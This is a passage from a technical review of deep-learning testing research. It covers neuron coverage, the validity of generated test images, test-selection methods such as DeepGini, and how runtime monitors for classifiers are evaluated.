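There are also reasons to expect the analogy with code to fail. Yan and colleagues note that a line of code either runs or doesn't, while a neuron's output varies continuously, and the meaning may lie in the pattern across many neurons. Testers of ordinary software assume that inputs that run the same code will pass or fail together. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, note that adversarial images break this assumption. The value of code coverage is itself disputed. Yan and colleagues regard its link with software quality as well established, but Harel-Canada and colleagues cite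 work by Inozemtseva and colleagues that found it a poor guide to detecting defects.

### Refined coverage measures

Those who propose refined measures reply, in effect, that neuron coverage is a sound idea but the counting is too crude. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) argue in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* that testers should first identify the parts of a network that matter most to its decisions, then judge the variety of a test set by those parts. They report good results on several systems and with advanced attacks.

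Kim, Feldt and Yoo's surprise coverage departs further from the analogy with code. It measures how much a network's pattern of outputs for a test image differs from the patterns for its training images, then how much of the range of these differences the test set covers. In Chen and colleagues' fixed-size comparison, one version did much better than any neuron count, with a correlation that was at least moderate for five of the nine network-dataset pairs and above 0.9 for LeNet-5 on MNIST.

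Surprise coverage requires an upper limit, though, above which images are probably too unusual to be relevant. Chen and colleagues had set this limit at the highest value in their data. When they lowered it to exclude the most surprising tenth of the images, the correlations for LeNet-5 dropped to between −0.23 and 0.08. They knew of no guidance on where to set it. Researchers who chose the limit after seeing their results could support almost any conclusion, so a convincing test would have to fix it in advance.

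Researchers were still arguing over refinements to neuron coverage in 2026. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) critically reviews a newer criterion, which uses whole layers and the distribution of their outputs instead of single neurons, and discusses the implications for coverage testing in general. Jinhan Kim and co-author Shin Yoo had helped to invent surprise coverage. Plain neuron coverage is still used as a target in tools that generate test images and as a baseline for methods of ordering tests.

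### Images that people can't read or would label differently

How researchers count failures in these studies is a separate problem, which better measures of coverage would not solve. To avoid labelling new images, test generators alter an image with a known label and assume that the label still applies. If the alteration turns a 5 into a smudge, no answer is right. If it turns the 5 into a 6, then "6" is the right answer, but the generator records it as a failure.

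In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) used human judgements to check whether generated images were valid. They called an image valid if a person could confidently give it one of the task's labels, even if it looked unrealistic. They ran five generators against classifiers for MNIST digits, photographed house numbers and ImageNet's photographs of objects. The classifiers had supposedly got every generated image wrong. On a crowdsourcing site, 220 people said what the images showed or that they showed nothing relevant. Two people judged each image, and the researchers discarded images if the two disagreed about validity.

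For the digits and house numbers, each generator supplied 100 images, all of which had started as a 5:

| Generator | Digits: valid | Digits: valid images that kept their label | House numbers: valid | House numbers: valid images that kept their label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
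| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

On average, only 38% of the valid house numbers kept their label. Sinvad, which uses a second neural network to create images, produced convincing house numbers, but people usually saw a digit other than 5. Each generator had reported 100 failures on house numbers. Multiplying the share of valid images by the share of those that kept their label suggests that people would confirm about 61% of DeepXplore's failures and 8% of Sinvad's, counting only images on which the judges agreed. These estimates are somewhat low, because an image that lost its label can still reveal an error if the classifier's answer also differs from what people see.

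These percentages depend on the starting digit, since a 5 may change into another digit more easily than a 1 does. They also leave out the ambiguous images. The judges disagreed on 24% to 32% of each generator's house numbers. On ImageNet, the generators supplied only 20 images each, and the judges agreed on just ten of Sinvad's.

### Automatic checks on generated images

Because human judges are expensive, researchers have built automatic validators. Riccio and Tonella tested two, DAIV and SelfOracle. Each uses a network that learns to compress and rebuild the training images. The network usually rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so the validator rejects an image if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original. The two validators agreed with people on 78% of images on average.

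That average hides some serious failures. DeepXplore often turned the black background of MNIST digits grey. People agreed on 93 of the DeepXplore digits, judging 75 readable and 18 unreadable. DAIV accepted only ten of the 75 readable digits, but all 18 unreadable ones. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image. The validators check whether an input resembles the training data (out-of-distribution detection), which turned out to be a poor proxy for whether a person can recognise the image.

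In *DEEPNAQQAL* (2026), Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues trained a validator directly on people's judgments. They took a network already trained to classify photographs and retrained only its final layers to predict whether people would accept an image. The table compares their validator with the best of six alternatives and with GPT-5.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2025 that received written instructions but no examples. The last column shows how a validator that accepted every image would do. This can be calculated from Riccio and Tonella's counts because Maryam and colleagues reused their digits and house numbers.

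| Agreement with people | DeepNaqqal | Best alternative | GPT-5.1 | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.0% | 83.4% | 78.2% | about 96% |
| House numbers | 85.9% | 79.2% | 75.2% | about 81% |
| ImageNet | 96.1% | 94.7% | 92.2% | – |

DeepNaqqal beats every alternative, but several of the alternatives do worse than having no validator and accepting every image. Its lead over accepting every image almost disappears with unfamiliar generators. When Maryam and colleagues tested it on images from a generator they had left out of its training, average agreement was 96.0% for digits and 81.9% for house numbers, while accepting every image would score 95.9% and 80.9%.

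Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether a validator accepts bad images or rejects good ones. People rejected many of DeepJanus's house-number images. DeepNaqqal scored 73.7% on them without having been trained on that generator's output, while accepting every image would have scored about 61%. People accepted nearly all of DLFuzz's house-number images, so accepting every image would have scored about 96%. DeepNaqqal scored 84.9%, so it must have rejected some images that people accepted. Recall and the false-positive rate would show the two kinds of error separately.

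No validator of this kind detects changed labels. A 5 that has been altered into a clear 1 is still a valid image, so even a perfect validator would accept most of Sinvad's false failures.

### Counting distinct faults

Some real failures are duplicates of each other. Suppose the road-sign classifier misreads any stop sign with a sticker in one corner. A generator could produce 500 such images, and a single round of retraining might fix all 500 failures. Pei and colleagues warned in 2017 that anyone can produce more failures by making tiny changes to an image that already causes one. Counting duplicates separately also overstates the sample size in a statistical test.

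Aghababaeyan and colleagues therefore counted faults instead of failures. They clustered misclassified images that had similar visual features and that the network had got wrong in a similar way, and counted each cluster as one fault. In experiments with four datasets and five networks, the number of faults a test set found was not correlated with its coverage, but was positively correlated with a measure called geometric diversity.

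Geometric diversity is computed without the network under test. A separate, pretrained network converts each image into a vector of visual features. If these vectors are the rows of a matrix V, the diversity of the set is det(VVᵀ), the square of the volume they span. For two vectors of length 1, this is 1 if they are at a right angle, about 0.03 if the angle is 10 degrees, and 0 if the images are identical.

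Part of that correlation may arise because the clusters and the diversity measure both depend on visual features. A test set that covers a wider range of features will tend to fall into more clusters, whatever caused the failures. The grouping also assumes that failures share a cause when the images look alike and fail in the same way. A stronger test would be to retrain the network on some images from one cluster and check whether this fixes the failures in the rest of that cluster but not those in other clusters.

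### When the predictor and the outcome share an error

Studies of neuron coverage treat coverage as the predictor and the number of failures as the outcome. Both are proxies, and construct validity can fail for each. Unrelated errors in the two measures would mostly hide a real relation, but the errors can share a cause. A badly corrupted image can push neurons to unusual outputs, which raises coverage, and can also be misclassified because nobody could have classified it. Corruption would then produce a correlation between coverage and failures even if coverage were useless for finding real faults.

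Chen and colleagues' results contain a likely example. One of their coverage measures counts neurons whose output goes above anything seen in training. For a CIFAR-10 network, its correlation with the share of adversarial images was 0.72 when they made them with an older attack that doesn't try to keep the changes small. With three attacks that do, the correlation was between 0.06 and 0.14. Researchers who used only the older attack would have concluded that the measure works. Chen and colleagues suspect that this attack produces images further from the natural ones, some of them irrelevant to the task.

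Harel-Canada and colleagues compared coverage with automatic scores for how natural the images looked. In 44 of 64 correlations, higher coverage went with less natural images. Riccio and Tonella also cite Dola and colleagues, who found that invalid images raise coverage scores.

Improving only one of the two measures does not solve this problem. If a study counts every misclassified image as a failure, a refined coverage measure could still do well by rewarding corruption. Human checks on the failures would remove that advantage, but they wouldn't make coverage measure anything more relevant. Aghababaeyan and colleagues used natural images to avoid artificial corruption and clustered the failures to avoid counting duplicates. Under those conditions, they found no correlation between coverage and faults. With natural images, however, testers can find only the failures that occur in pictures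 somebody has already taken and labelled.

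## Fair comparison of test-selection methods (2020–2026)

Researchers also used neuron coverage to choose which images to label, and newer methods beat it easily. It is harder to tell whether the newer methods are good, because the result of a comparison depends on the test images, the competing methods and the classifier. Researchers have most closely checked DeepGini, a simple method that is now a standard baseline.

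### DeepGini and how researchers score it

Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, ranked images using nothing but the probabilities that the classifier gives to the classes. If these are p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then:

DeepGini = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N²)

This is the chance that two classes drawn at random with those probabilities would differ. It is 0 when the classifier puts everything on one class and highest when it gives every class the same probability. The tester labels the images with the highest scores first. Here are two outputs from a classifier with three classes:

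| Output | Sum of squares | DeepGini | 1 − highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.48, 0.02 | 0.2500 + 0.2304 + 0.0004 = 0.4808 | 0.519 | 0.50 |
| 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.9025 + 0.0009 + 0.0004 = 0.9038 | 0.096 | 0.05 |

The near-tied image ranks first and the confident one last. Ranking by the highest probability, an even simpler method shown in the last column, gives the same order. Ma and Papadakis (2019), in *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems*, proposed ranking by uncertainty at about the same time. They reported that retraining on the selected images improved accuracy by up to 80% more than random selection did on one dataset, and up to 29% more on another.

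To compare rankings, researchers use the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD. Suppose a test set has n images, the classifier gets k of them wrong, and the ranking puts those errors at positions o₁ to o_k. Then:

APFD = 1 − (o₁ + … + o_k) ÷ (k × n) + 1 ÷ (2n)

With ten images and two errors, a ranking that puts the errors first and second scores 90%. If they come first and fourth, it scores 80%, and if they come last, 10%. A random order scores 50% on average. With k errors among n images, the best possible score is 1 − k/(2n), so it falls as the classifier gets worse. For a classifier that is wrong 30% of the time, no ranking can exceed 85%. Feng and colleagues therefore rescaled their scores so that the best possible ranking gets 100% and the worst gets 0%.

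APFD counts every misclassified image as a separate fault, including duplicates. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, therefore counted clusters of similar errors as well as single errors.

On the MNIST digits, DeepGini scored 98.4% with the 10,000 ordinary test images and 99.1% after Feng and colleagues added 39,705 adversarial images. The best competitor, surprise coverage, scored 65.8% on the ordinary images and about 50% on the mixture.

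The competing methods were weak, though. At one threshold, 22 images reached the same neuron coverage as the whole test set, so looking for newly covered neurons was no help in ordering the other 9,978. Feng and colleagues called entropy, an older measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, "almost equivalent" to DeepGini. But they didn't test entropy or the highest probability, even though both use the same output as DeepGini and take almost no computation.

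### Adversarial test data as a confounder

Michael Weiss and Paolo Tonella replicated the study in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022) and found a problem with the adversarial images. They point out that most attacks change an image only enough to produce a wrong answer. Suppose the classifier gives "stop" a probability of 0.95 for an image of a stop sign. An attack raises the probability of another sign until it just overtakes "stop", leaving an output like (0.50, 0.48, 0.02). DeepGini then scores the image at 0.519 and moves it to the front of the test order. Neuron coverage and surprise coverage don't use the final probabilities, so they don't have this advantage.

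The way the researchers produced the errors is therefore a confounder. DeepGini might do better because it gives high scores to images that the classifier is likely to get wrong, or because it gives high scores to images on which an attack has just stopped. These two kinds of image would differ in use. If fog makes the classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign with a probability of 0.95, DeepGini gives that error a score of 0.096, the same score as a correct answer with the same output probabilities.

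Weiss and Tonella inferred this from how attacks work and did not measure how many adversarial outputs were near ties. The size of the advantage probably depends on the attack. FGSM, one of the four attacks that Feng and colleagues used, takes a single step of a fixed size, which can move an image well past the point where the model's answer changes.

### What the replication found

Weiss and Tonella wrote their own code without consulting the original code, so that they wouldn't repeat its bugs. They kept MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10, and replaced the photographed house numbers with IMDb film reviews, which a language model classified as positive or negative. They trained the classifier for each dataset 100 times. Including the retraining experiments, they trained 32,200 models.

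They also replaced the adversarial images with corrupted ones, which imitate damage that happens in practice. They blurred, darkened or rotated images or added noise to them, and they added typos and wrong autocorrections to the reviews. Corrupted data doesn't depend on the classifier, so it can't be tailored to the classifier's output. But like the images from test generators, it can end up with the wrong label, for instance if a wrong autocorrection changes a review's meaning.

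The table shows APFD scores for DeepGini, the highest probability, distance-based surprise (the best of the surprise methods) and plain neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.75. Each corrupted set also contains the ordinary inputs.

| Test set | DeepGini | Highest probability | Distance-based surprise | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.2% | 98.2% | 92.5% | 43.8% |
| MNIST, corrupted | 87.8% | 88.1% | 69.7% | 48.7% |
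| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 86.4% | 86.4% | 76.7% | 42.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, corrupted | 72.4% | 72.3% | 71.5% | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 70.9% | 70.8% | 61.2% | 48.9% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 68.9% | 68.8% | 57.9% | 46.7% |
| IMDb, ordinary | 73.5% | 73.5% | 66.2% | 26.6% |
| IMDb, corrupted | 68.9% | 68.9% | 65.2% | 30.8% |

The main finding held, with DeepGini beating neuron coverage and surprise on every dataset. DeepGini was also much faster, taking about a second on MNIST, while distance-based surprise took more than 17 minutes.

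DeepGini's score on MNIST fell from 99.1% with adversarial images in the test set to 87.8% with corrupted images. Rescaling explains little of this drop, because if the second figure is unscaled, rescaling would raise it only to about 90%. Differences between the two teams' code probably don't explain it either, since the teams' scores for ordinary images were almost the same.

But corrupted images are also harder for other methods to rank. Distance-based surprise fell by 23 points on MNIST and DeepGini by 10, so DeepGini's lead over it grew. The adversarial images probably inflated DeepGini's score, but they didn't create its lead. Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They compared 15 selection methods on adversarial, corrupted and three other kinds of changed data, and found no clear change in performance from one kind to another.

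Nobody had tested whether DeepGini was better than simpler methods until Weiss and Tonella found that it was not. Its results were never more than 0.3 points from those of the highest-probability method. They compared all 39 methods in pairs and multiplied each p-value by 741, the number of comparisons, to guard against chance findings. They found no significant difference between DeepGini, entropy and the highest probability. The study is unlikely to have missed a difference because it was too small, given its 100 training runs and such narrow gaps.

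DeepGini, entropy and the highest probability were bound to tie on the IMDb film reviews. With only two classes, the second probability is 1 minus the first, so all three methods always rank the inputs in the same order. The IMDb results therefore help compare DeepGini with surprise, but not with simpler measures of the model's output.

The independent code also gave a different result for one coverage method, which counts the most active neurons in each layer. The method scored 2.3% in the original study and 49.8% in the replication, a discrepancy that neither paper discusses. In the original study, the method reached its maximum after 86 images, and the remaining images were tied. Ordering tied images randomly would give a score close to 50%, so the original figure probably reflects how the first team's code handled ties.

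### Retraining and the random baseline

Feng and colleagues also retrained classifiers on the adversarial images that each method ranked in the top 10%. Classifiers retrained on DeepGini's top 10% averaged 96% accuracy on other adversarial images, compared with 83–85% for the coverage methods.

Weiss and Tonella's version of this experiment gave much smaller differences. They split each test set in two, retrained on inputs each method selected from one half, and measured accuracy on the other half. They also retrained on randomly chosen inputs. On the corrupted MNIST set, accuracy was 93.7% before retraining, 95.5% after retraining on random images and 96.4% after retraining on DeepGini's selection. Random selection therefore gave about two-thirds of DeepGini's improvement. On the ordinary test sets, DeepGini's advantage over random selection was never more than 0.2 percentage points. On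 the corrupted reviews, two of the surprise methods did slightly better than DeepGini.

The results for neuron coverage show why a random baseline matters. Images selected by neuron coverage raised accuracy on the corrupted MNIST set from 93.7% to 94.7%, but randomly selected images raised it more.

Newer methods are designed to find the confident errors that DeepGini misses. In *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine two scores: how close an input is to a competing class, and how unlike the training examples of the predicted class it is. The second score could catch the stop sign in fog. They tested the method on ordinary, corrupted and adversarial data against 23 others, including one based on the model's highest class probability. It came first in 14 of 18 cases and second in the rest. Because they report results for all three kinds of data, readers can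 check whether the lead depends on adversarial images.

### Ten hazards in 30 papers

The DeepGini study's problems were common. For *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues collected 86 papers from 2018 to 2022 and examined the 30 from leading software engineering venues. They looked for ten hazards, grouped by stage of the work. The table groups the hazards by kind of validity instead and, for each hazard, counts only the papers to which it could apply.

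| Kind of validity | Hazard | Papers affected |
|---|---|---|
| External | Outdated classifiers | 7 of 30 |
| External | Only classifiers with no defence against attacks | 22 of 24 |
| External | Classifiers trained without altered copies of the images | 12 of 14 |
| External | Poorly tuned settings | 12 of 14 |
| Construct | Unsuitable metrics | 16 of 30 |
| Construct | Reused seeds | 7 of 9 |
| Construct | No test with the strongest available attacks | 30 of 30 |
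| Internal | No extra-training baseline | 7 of 9 |
| Internal | No altered copies of the images during retraining | 6 of 9 |
| Internal | No comparison with standard adversarial training | 8 of 8 |

The four external hazards all make the classifier weak. A weak classifier has many errors to find and much room to improve, so a method that helps it may not help a good one. Some weaknesses could also put a method at a disadvantage. *DeepGD* (2023) warns that a poorly trained classifier's output does not reliably indicate its errors, which would hurt DeepGini in particular.

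Neuron coverage and the raw number of errors found, duplicates included, are unsuitable metrics for comparing test-selection methods. Some methods make new test images from existing images, called seeds. If a team retrains a classifier on images made from certain seeds and then tests it on the same seeds, the result partly reflects how well the classifier remembers them. This is a form of data leakage, in which information from the test reaches the training. An extra-training baseline is a classifier trained for just as long on its original data, which helps separate the effect of the new images from that of the additional training.

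The counts for undefended classifiers may overstate the hazard. Ghamizi and colleagues describe all 22 papers as evaluating improvements in robustness, but elsewhere they say that 21 of the 30 papers didn't aim at robustness. So at most nine of the 22 can have aimed at it, and the hazard matters less for the others.

### What the hazards did in experiments

Ghamizi and colleagues then tested the hazards on six CIFAR-10 classifiers, five of which had defences against attacks. Reused seeds had the clearest effect. The next table concerns one of the defended classifiers, which at first classified 63.4% of images correctly under AutoAttack, a strong set of attacks. The researchers retrained it on adversarial versions of images that three methods had chosen:

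| Method | Accuracy under attack, separate test images | Accuracy under attack, reused seeds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 57.6% | 96.2% |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 63.9% | 92.4% |
| Neuron coverage | 57.0% | 87.4% |

Retraining with DeepGini made the classifier worse on separate images. When seeds were reused, the same procedure seems to have produced a huge improvement, and DeepGini moved from second place to first. Leakage raised all 24 figures that Ghamizi and colleagues report for DeepGini, by between 1 and 39 points. Because the increases varied so much, a comparison can be unfair even when every method in it had the same leak.

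Measured accuracy also depended on the attack. After retraining guided by neuron coverage, the undefended classifier got 67.9% of images right under FGSM but only 23.8% under AutoAttack.

One classifier's accuracy on ordinary images rose from 87.0% to 88.6% after retraining with images DeepGini selected, but the extra-training baseline, which used the original data, raised it to 93.5%. This comparison is confounded because the baseline used the whole training set, while the runs guided by a selection method used only half of it plus the tenth of the other half that the method had picked. Ghamizi and colleagues say that random alterations gave every run the same amount of distinct data, but a classifier may learn less from altered copies of fewer originals.

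They also state that standard adversarial training always gave the best robustness, but in their AutoAttack results it did so for only four of the six classifiers. DeepGini did better on one of the other two (66.2% against 64.8%), and likelihood-based surprise did better on the second (63.9% against 62.2%).

Their test of selection itself is the least convincing. They randomly divided 1,000 images into 40 groups of 25 and checked whether each method's score for a group correlated with the classifier's accuracy on that group. For the undefended classifier, a group of ordinary images contained only 1.3 errors on average, so there were few errors for a score to predict. The test also can't show how well a method ranks the images within a group.

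Some of the correlations are hard to believe. A good method should give high scores to groups with low accuracy, but DeepGini's strong correlations were all in the opposite direction. If they are correct, DeepGini is worse than random selection, which contradicts Weiss and Tonella's results. A reversed sign in the calculation seems more likely. For likelihood-based surprise, changing one setting from 100 to 300 moved a correlation from 0.91 to −0.84. This may show how much settings matter, as Ghamizi and colleagues conclude, or that this test is unstable.

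### Whether the surveyed papers were wrong

Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that all ten hazards "have the potential to invalidate experimental findings". They extracted the metrics that six published methods rely on, such as neuron coverage and DeepGini, and tested these metrics separately from the complete methods. They did not rerun the experiments in the 30 papers. They explain that, for each hazard, they needed only one case in which addressing it would change the conclusion.

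This supports a warning to researchers, but it doesn't show how many of the 30 papers reached false conclusions. Twenty-one of them never retrained a classifier, so reused seeds and a missing extra-training baseline can't have affected them. To find out whether the others were affected, somebody would have to repeat each study without the hazard. Weiss and Tonella did roughly that for DeepGini. The original study tested on adversarial data, left out the simplest competing methods and reported no statistical analysis of repeated training runs. The replication supported its central claim but not its large gains from retraining.

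None of the ten hazards concerns conclusion validity. Ghamizi and colleagues advise against repeating experiments to establish statistical significance, because the standard deviation across their five repetitions was below 1%. Weiss and Tonella repeated everything 100 times because chance in training can strongly affect a method's score.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Ghamizi and colleagues started from classifiers that others had trained, which removes much of the variation, and confirming a 39-point effect of leakage doesn't take 100 runs. But most of the retraining gains that Weiss and Tonella measured were below one point. With a standard deviation of nearly 1%, a single run could easily rank the wrong method first. The same applies to some of Ghamizi and colleagues' comparisons, such as 75.2% for extra training against 75.1% for likelihood-based surprise.

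### Language models that classify code

Most of this evidence comes from images. Of 26 papers on test selection that Zhang and colleagues surveyed, 23 used image data. In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) checked whether the rankings also hold for language models that classify code. They tested 17 models on three tasks: recognising when two pieces of code do the same thing, finding security flaws, and identifying maintenance problems that programmers had admitted to in their code.

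In this comparison, each selection method is a score, such as DeepGini, combined with a rule for sampling inputs by that score. The experiments covered seven scores with 12 rules, plus simple random sampling, and repeated each combination 30 times. The detailed results are for a budget of 200 labels.

A tester can use those 200 labels to find as many failures as possible or to estimate how often the model fails overall, but these goals conflict. Picking inputs that look risky finds more failures, but the sample then exaggerates the failure rate. The tester can correct for this by giving less weight to inputs that were more likely to be picked, but the estimate may become less precise. On security flaws, DeepEST, a rule guided by the model's highest probability, typically found 95 failures, compared with 77 for random sampling. But its accuracy estimates were typically off by 8.5 percentage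 points, compared with 3.4 for random sampling.

The earlier rankings for finding failures largely held. DeepEST and RHC-Sampling, two rules that had done well on images, were again the best overall. The best scores were the highest probability and the margin, the gap between the two highest probabilities. DeepGini again had no general advantage over these two scores.

Even when these scores give different results, one isn't necessarily more informative than another. Two of the tasks have only two classes, so the highest probability, the margin, entropy and DeepGini all put the inputs in the same order. In one of those tasks, matching pieces of code, the number of failures found with RHC-Sampling still ranged from 83 to 92 depending on the score. Since the order was identical, the gap must come from how the sampling rule converts scores into selection probabilities, or from chance.

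Asgari and colleagues report that the rankings of rules for estimating accuracy held only partly for code. Random sampling had often been among the best rules for image classifiers, but for code it ranked below two rules that spread the sample across low, middle and high scores. This is weaker evidence of a difference between images and code than it appears, because nobody had tried those two rules on image classifiers in this way, and they might have beaten random sampling there too. Random sampling still did well against the older rules, several of which failed to beat it consistently.

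One reversal is between two scores that the earlier work had already compared. In that work, which used images, distance-based surprise estimated accuracy best and likelihood-based surprise came second. On code, likelihood-based surprise did better over all budgets, although distance-based surprise remained strong at 200 labels. Asgari and colleagues suggest that code is different because a small change can introduce a serious error while a large one may leave the function unchanged. They didn't test this explanation, and the type of network changed along with the type of data.

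Weak models are a concern here too. Two of the binary classifiers were right only 44% and 46% of the time, so some of the results describe how to find errors in models too inaccurate to use. The study also leaves out models that write code. DeepGini and similar methods need a single set of class probabilities, but a generated program is a long sequence of choices, so researchers would first have to define uncertainty and failure for it.

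## Runtime monitors judged by unfamiliar inputs or by errors (2017–2026)

The scores that rank images for labelling can also be used to monitor a classifier while it runs. For instance, a car could use the highest class probability to decide whether to act on a prediction. Somebody must first decide what the monitor should reject. Many researchers have asked for monitors that reject inputs unlike the training data, while others have asked for monitors that reject the classifier's mistakes. A monitor that does well by one of these standards can do badly by the other.

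### Fitting a monitor and setting its threshold

Engineers usually fit a monitor without any examples of unsafe inputs. They run the classifier on its own training images and record the features, which are the numbers that one of its last layers calculates for each image. Then they summarise what the features of ordinary images look like.

Outside-the-Box, one of the simpler monitors, stores the lowest and highest value of each feature for each class. Suppose a network has only two features, which range from 0.2 to 0.9 and from 0.5 to 0.8 on the stop signs in its training data. If the network labels a new image "stop", the monitor accepts the prediction if the image's features are 0.4 and 0.6, but rejects it if they are 0.4 and 0.1, because 0.1 is outside the second feature's range.

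Most monitors calculate a score instead, and engineers have to choose a rejection threshold. The score can be the distance from the image's features to the centre of the nearest class, adjusted for how much the features normally vary (the Mahalanobis distance). It can also be the highest class probability, which needs no fitting. With a threshold of 0.6 on this probability, the monitor rejects a prediction at 0.55 and accepts one at 0.95. A stricter threshold catches more errors but also rejects more correct predictions.

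### Two definitions of a correct rejection

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for a perfect monitor under each standard. The monitor outputs 1 to reject an input x and 0 to accept it. In the formulas, f(x) is the classifier's answer and Ω(x) is the right answer.

Out-of-distribution detection: m(x) = 0 if x comes from the same distribution as the training data, and 1 otherwise.

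Out-of-model-scope detection: m_f(x) = 0 if f(x) = Ω(x), and 1 otherwise.

The formula for out-of-distribution detection doesn't include the classifier, f, so the inputs a monitor should reject are the same for every classifier trained on the same data. Under the error definition, retraining the classifier changes which inputs the monitor should reject.

Suppose a classifier trained on summer photographs correctly identifies a snow-covered stop sign. A monitor should raise an alarm under the novelty definition, but that alarm is false under the error definition. If the same classifier misreads a sharp image of an ordinary sign, the monitor should raise an alarm only under the error definition. Both definitions always require an alarm for an image whose class the classifier cannot output, such as a frog shown to a classifier of cats and dogs, because every available answer is wrong.

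The boundary of the training distribution is also hard to locate. Guérin and colleagues show a classifier whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% when they raised the brightness by factors of 2, 3 and 4, respectively. No particular factor marks where the images become out-of-distribution.

Guérin and colleagues regard unfamiliarity as an unnecessary proxy for error, since researchers with a labelled test set can count the errors directly. In 2017, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the highest class probability as a baseline and measured how well it detected both errors and unfamiliar inputs. Many later studies reported only how well a monitor detected unfamiliar inputs.

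### How the test mix changes the score

Imagine a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs and a classifier that gets 50 of 1,000 familiar images wrong. The tester adds some novel images, all of which the classifier must get wrong. The detector rejects every novel image and accepts every familiar one, including the 50 errors:

| Novel images added | Errors in total | Errors caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
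| 10 | 60 | 10 | 17% |
| 100 | 150 | 100 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 1,050 | 1,000 | 95% |

Every row uses the same detector and classifier, and the detector misses the same 50 errors. The rows differ only in how many novel images the tester chose to add. Researchers who mix equal numbers of familiar and novel images because two standard test sets happen to be the same size have made that choice without meaning to.

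Scoring monitors by novelty doesn't remove the problem, because precision still depends on the share of novel images in the test set. A monitor that rejects 90% of novel images and 5% of familiar ones would have a precision of 95% on 1,000 of each, since 900 of its 950 alarms would concern novel images. With 1,000 familiar images and ten novel ones, its precision would be 15%, or 9 of 59 alarms.

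Many researchers instead report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a monitor gives a higher rejection score to a random input it should reject than to a random input it should accept. Under the novelty definition, adding more novel images of the same kind leaves the AUROC unchanged on average. Under the error definition, it can change because the inputs to reject include both novel images and errors on familiar ones. Suppose a monitor ranks novel images above correct predictions 95% of the time and familiar errors above them 80% of the time. Its AUROC is 0.90 with 100 novel images and 50 familiar errors, but 0.94 with 1,000 novel images and the same 50 errors.

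### The perfect detector in experiments

Guérin and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and photographed house numbers as familiar data. They combined each of these datasets with nine unfamiliar ones in turn: three with novel classes, three with brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three with adversarial images. The 27 combinations, each used with two networks, gave 54 scenarios.

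They could simulate a perfect novelty detector because they knew which set each image came from. In the 18 scenarios with novel classes, the detector's median recall for the classifier's errors was below 93%. For altered and adversarial images, recall was lower, and precision also fell because the networks still classified many of those images correctly.

The 93% mostly reflects the mix of familiar and novel images. With equal numbers of each, a perfect novelty detector's recall is 1 ÷ (1 + the error rate on familiar images). *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) used the same pretrained networks and reports accuracies of 92–93% on CIFAR-10 and 73% on CIFAR-100. With those accuracies, the formula gives recalls of about 93% and 79%. If a car met one novel object in every 1,001 images and its classifier had the 5% error rate of the invented example, the perfect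 detector would catch one error in 51. The experiment confirms that a perfect novelty detector misses some errors, but it can't show how many it would miss on a road.

When Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors, Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for errors, but not for unfamiliar inputs. The benefit of ReAct, a modification that limits unusually large values inside the network, was also clearer when they scored monitors on detecting errors. Someone who chose a monitor by its results on unfamiliar inputs could therefore pick the wrong one.

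Five of the six monitors needed a threshold, and Guérin and colleagues gave each the one with the best F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR ÷ (P + R). Engineers can't find that threshold before they know the errors. The best threshold also depends on the definition of what a monitor should detect, so some of the change in rankings may come from the thresholds rather than the monitors' scores.

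The definition also affects which images to use for fitting. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Those images belong to the training distribution, so a novelty detector should accept them, but an error detector should not be fitted to treat them as safe. They also tend to be outliers, and a single outlier can greatly widen one of Outside-the-Box's ranges. Leaving them out raised a simple version's average recall for errors from 75% to 77%. Average precision stayed at 68%, although a statistical test detected a slight loss.

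### The threshold as a threat to validity

A high AUROC suggests that a good threshold exists, but engineers still have to find it before they know what will go wrong. Dang and colleagues tested how much this matters with 24 monitors and nine threats, which were kinds of novel, altered or adversarial images. They set thresholds using each of four collections of images: familiar images alone, familiar images plus the threat being tested, familiar images plus the eight other threats, and familiar images plus all nine threats. They also used two ways of choosing the best threshold, giving 1,728 results.

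Thresholds did best when the tuning data included the tested threat and no others. Adding the eight other threats did not make up for leaving out the tested one. In the direct comparison of the best version of each approach, tuning on familiar images alone did better on one measure and about equally well on the other. Dang and colleagues suggest that very different threats spread the scores so widely that no single threshold suits them all.

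Researchers often tune a monitor's threshold on half of an evaluation set and test on the other half. Although no image appears in both halves, the threshold is tuned to the same threat it is tested on. Engineers may not have foreseen that threat, and the result may not hold for a different one. If only some of the monitors in a comparison are tuned this way, the threshold is also a confounder.

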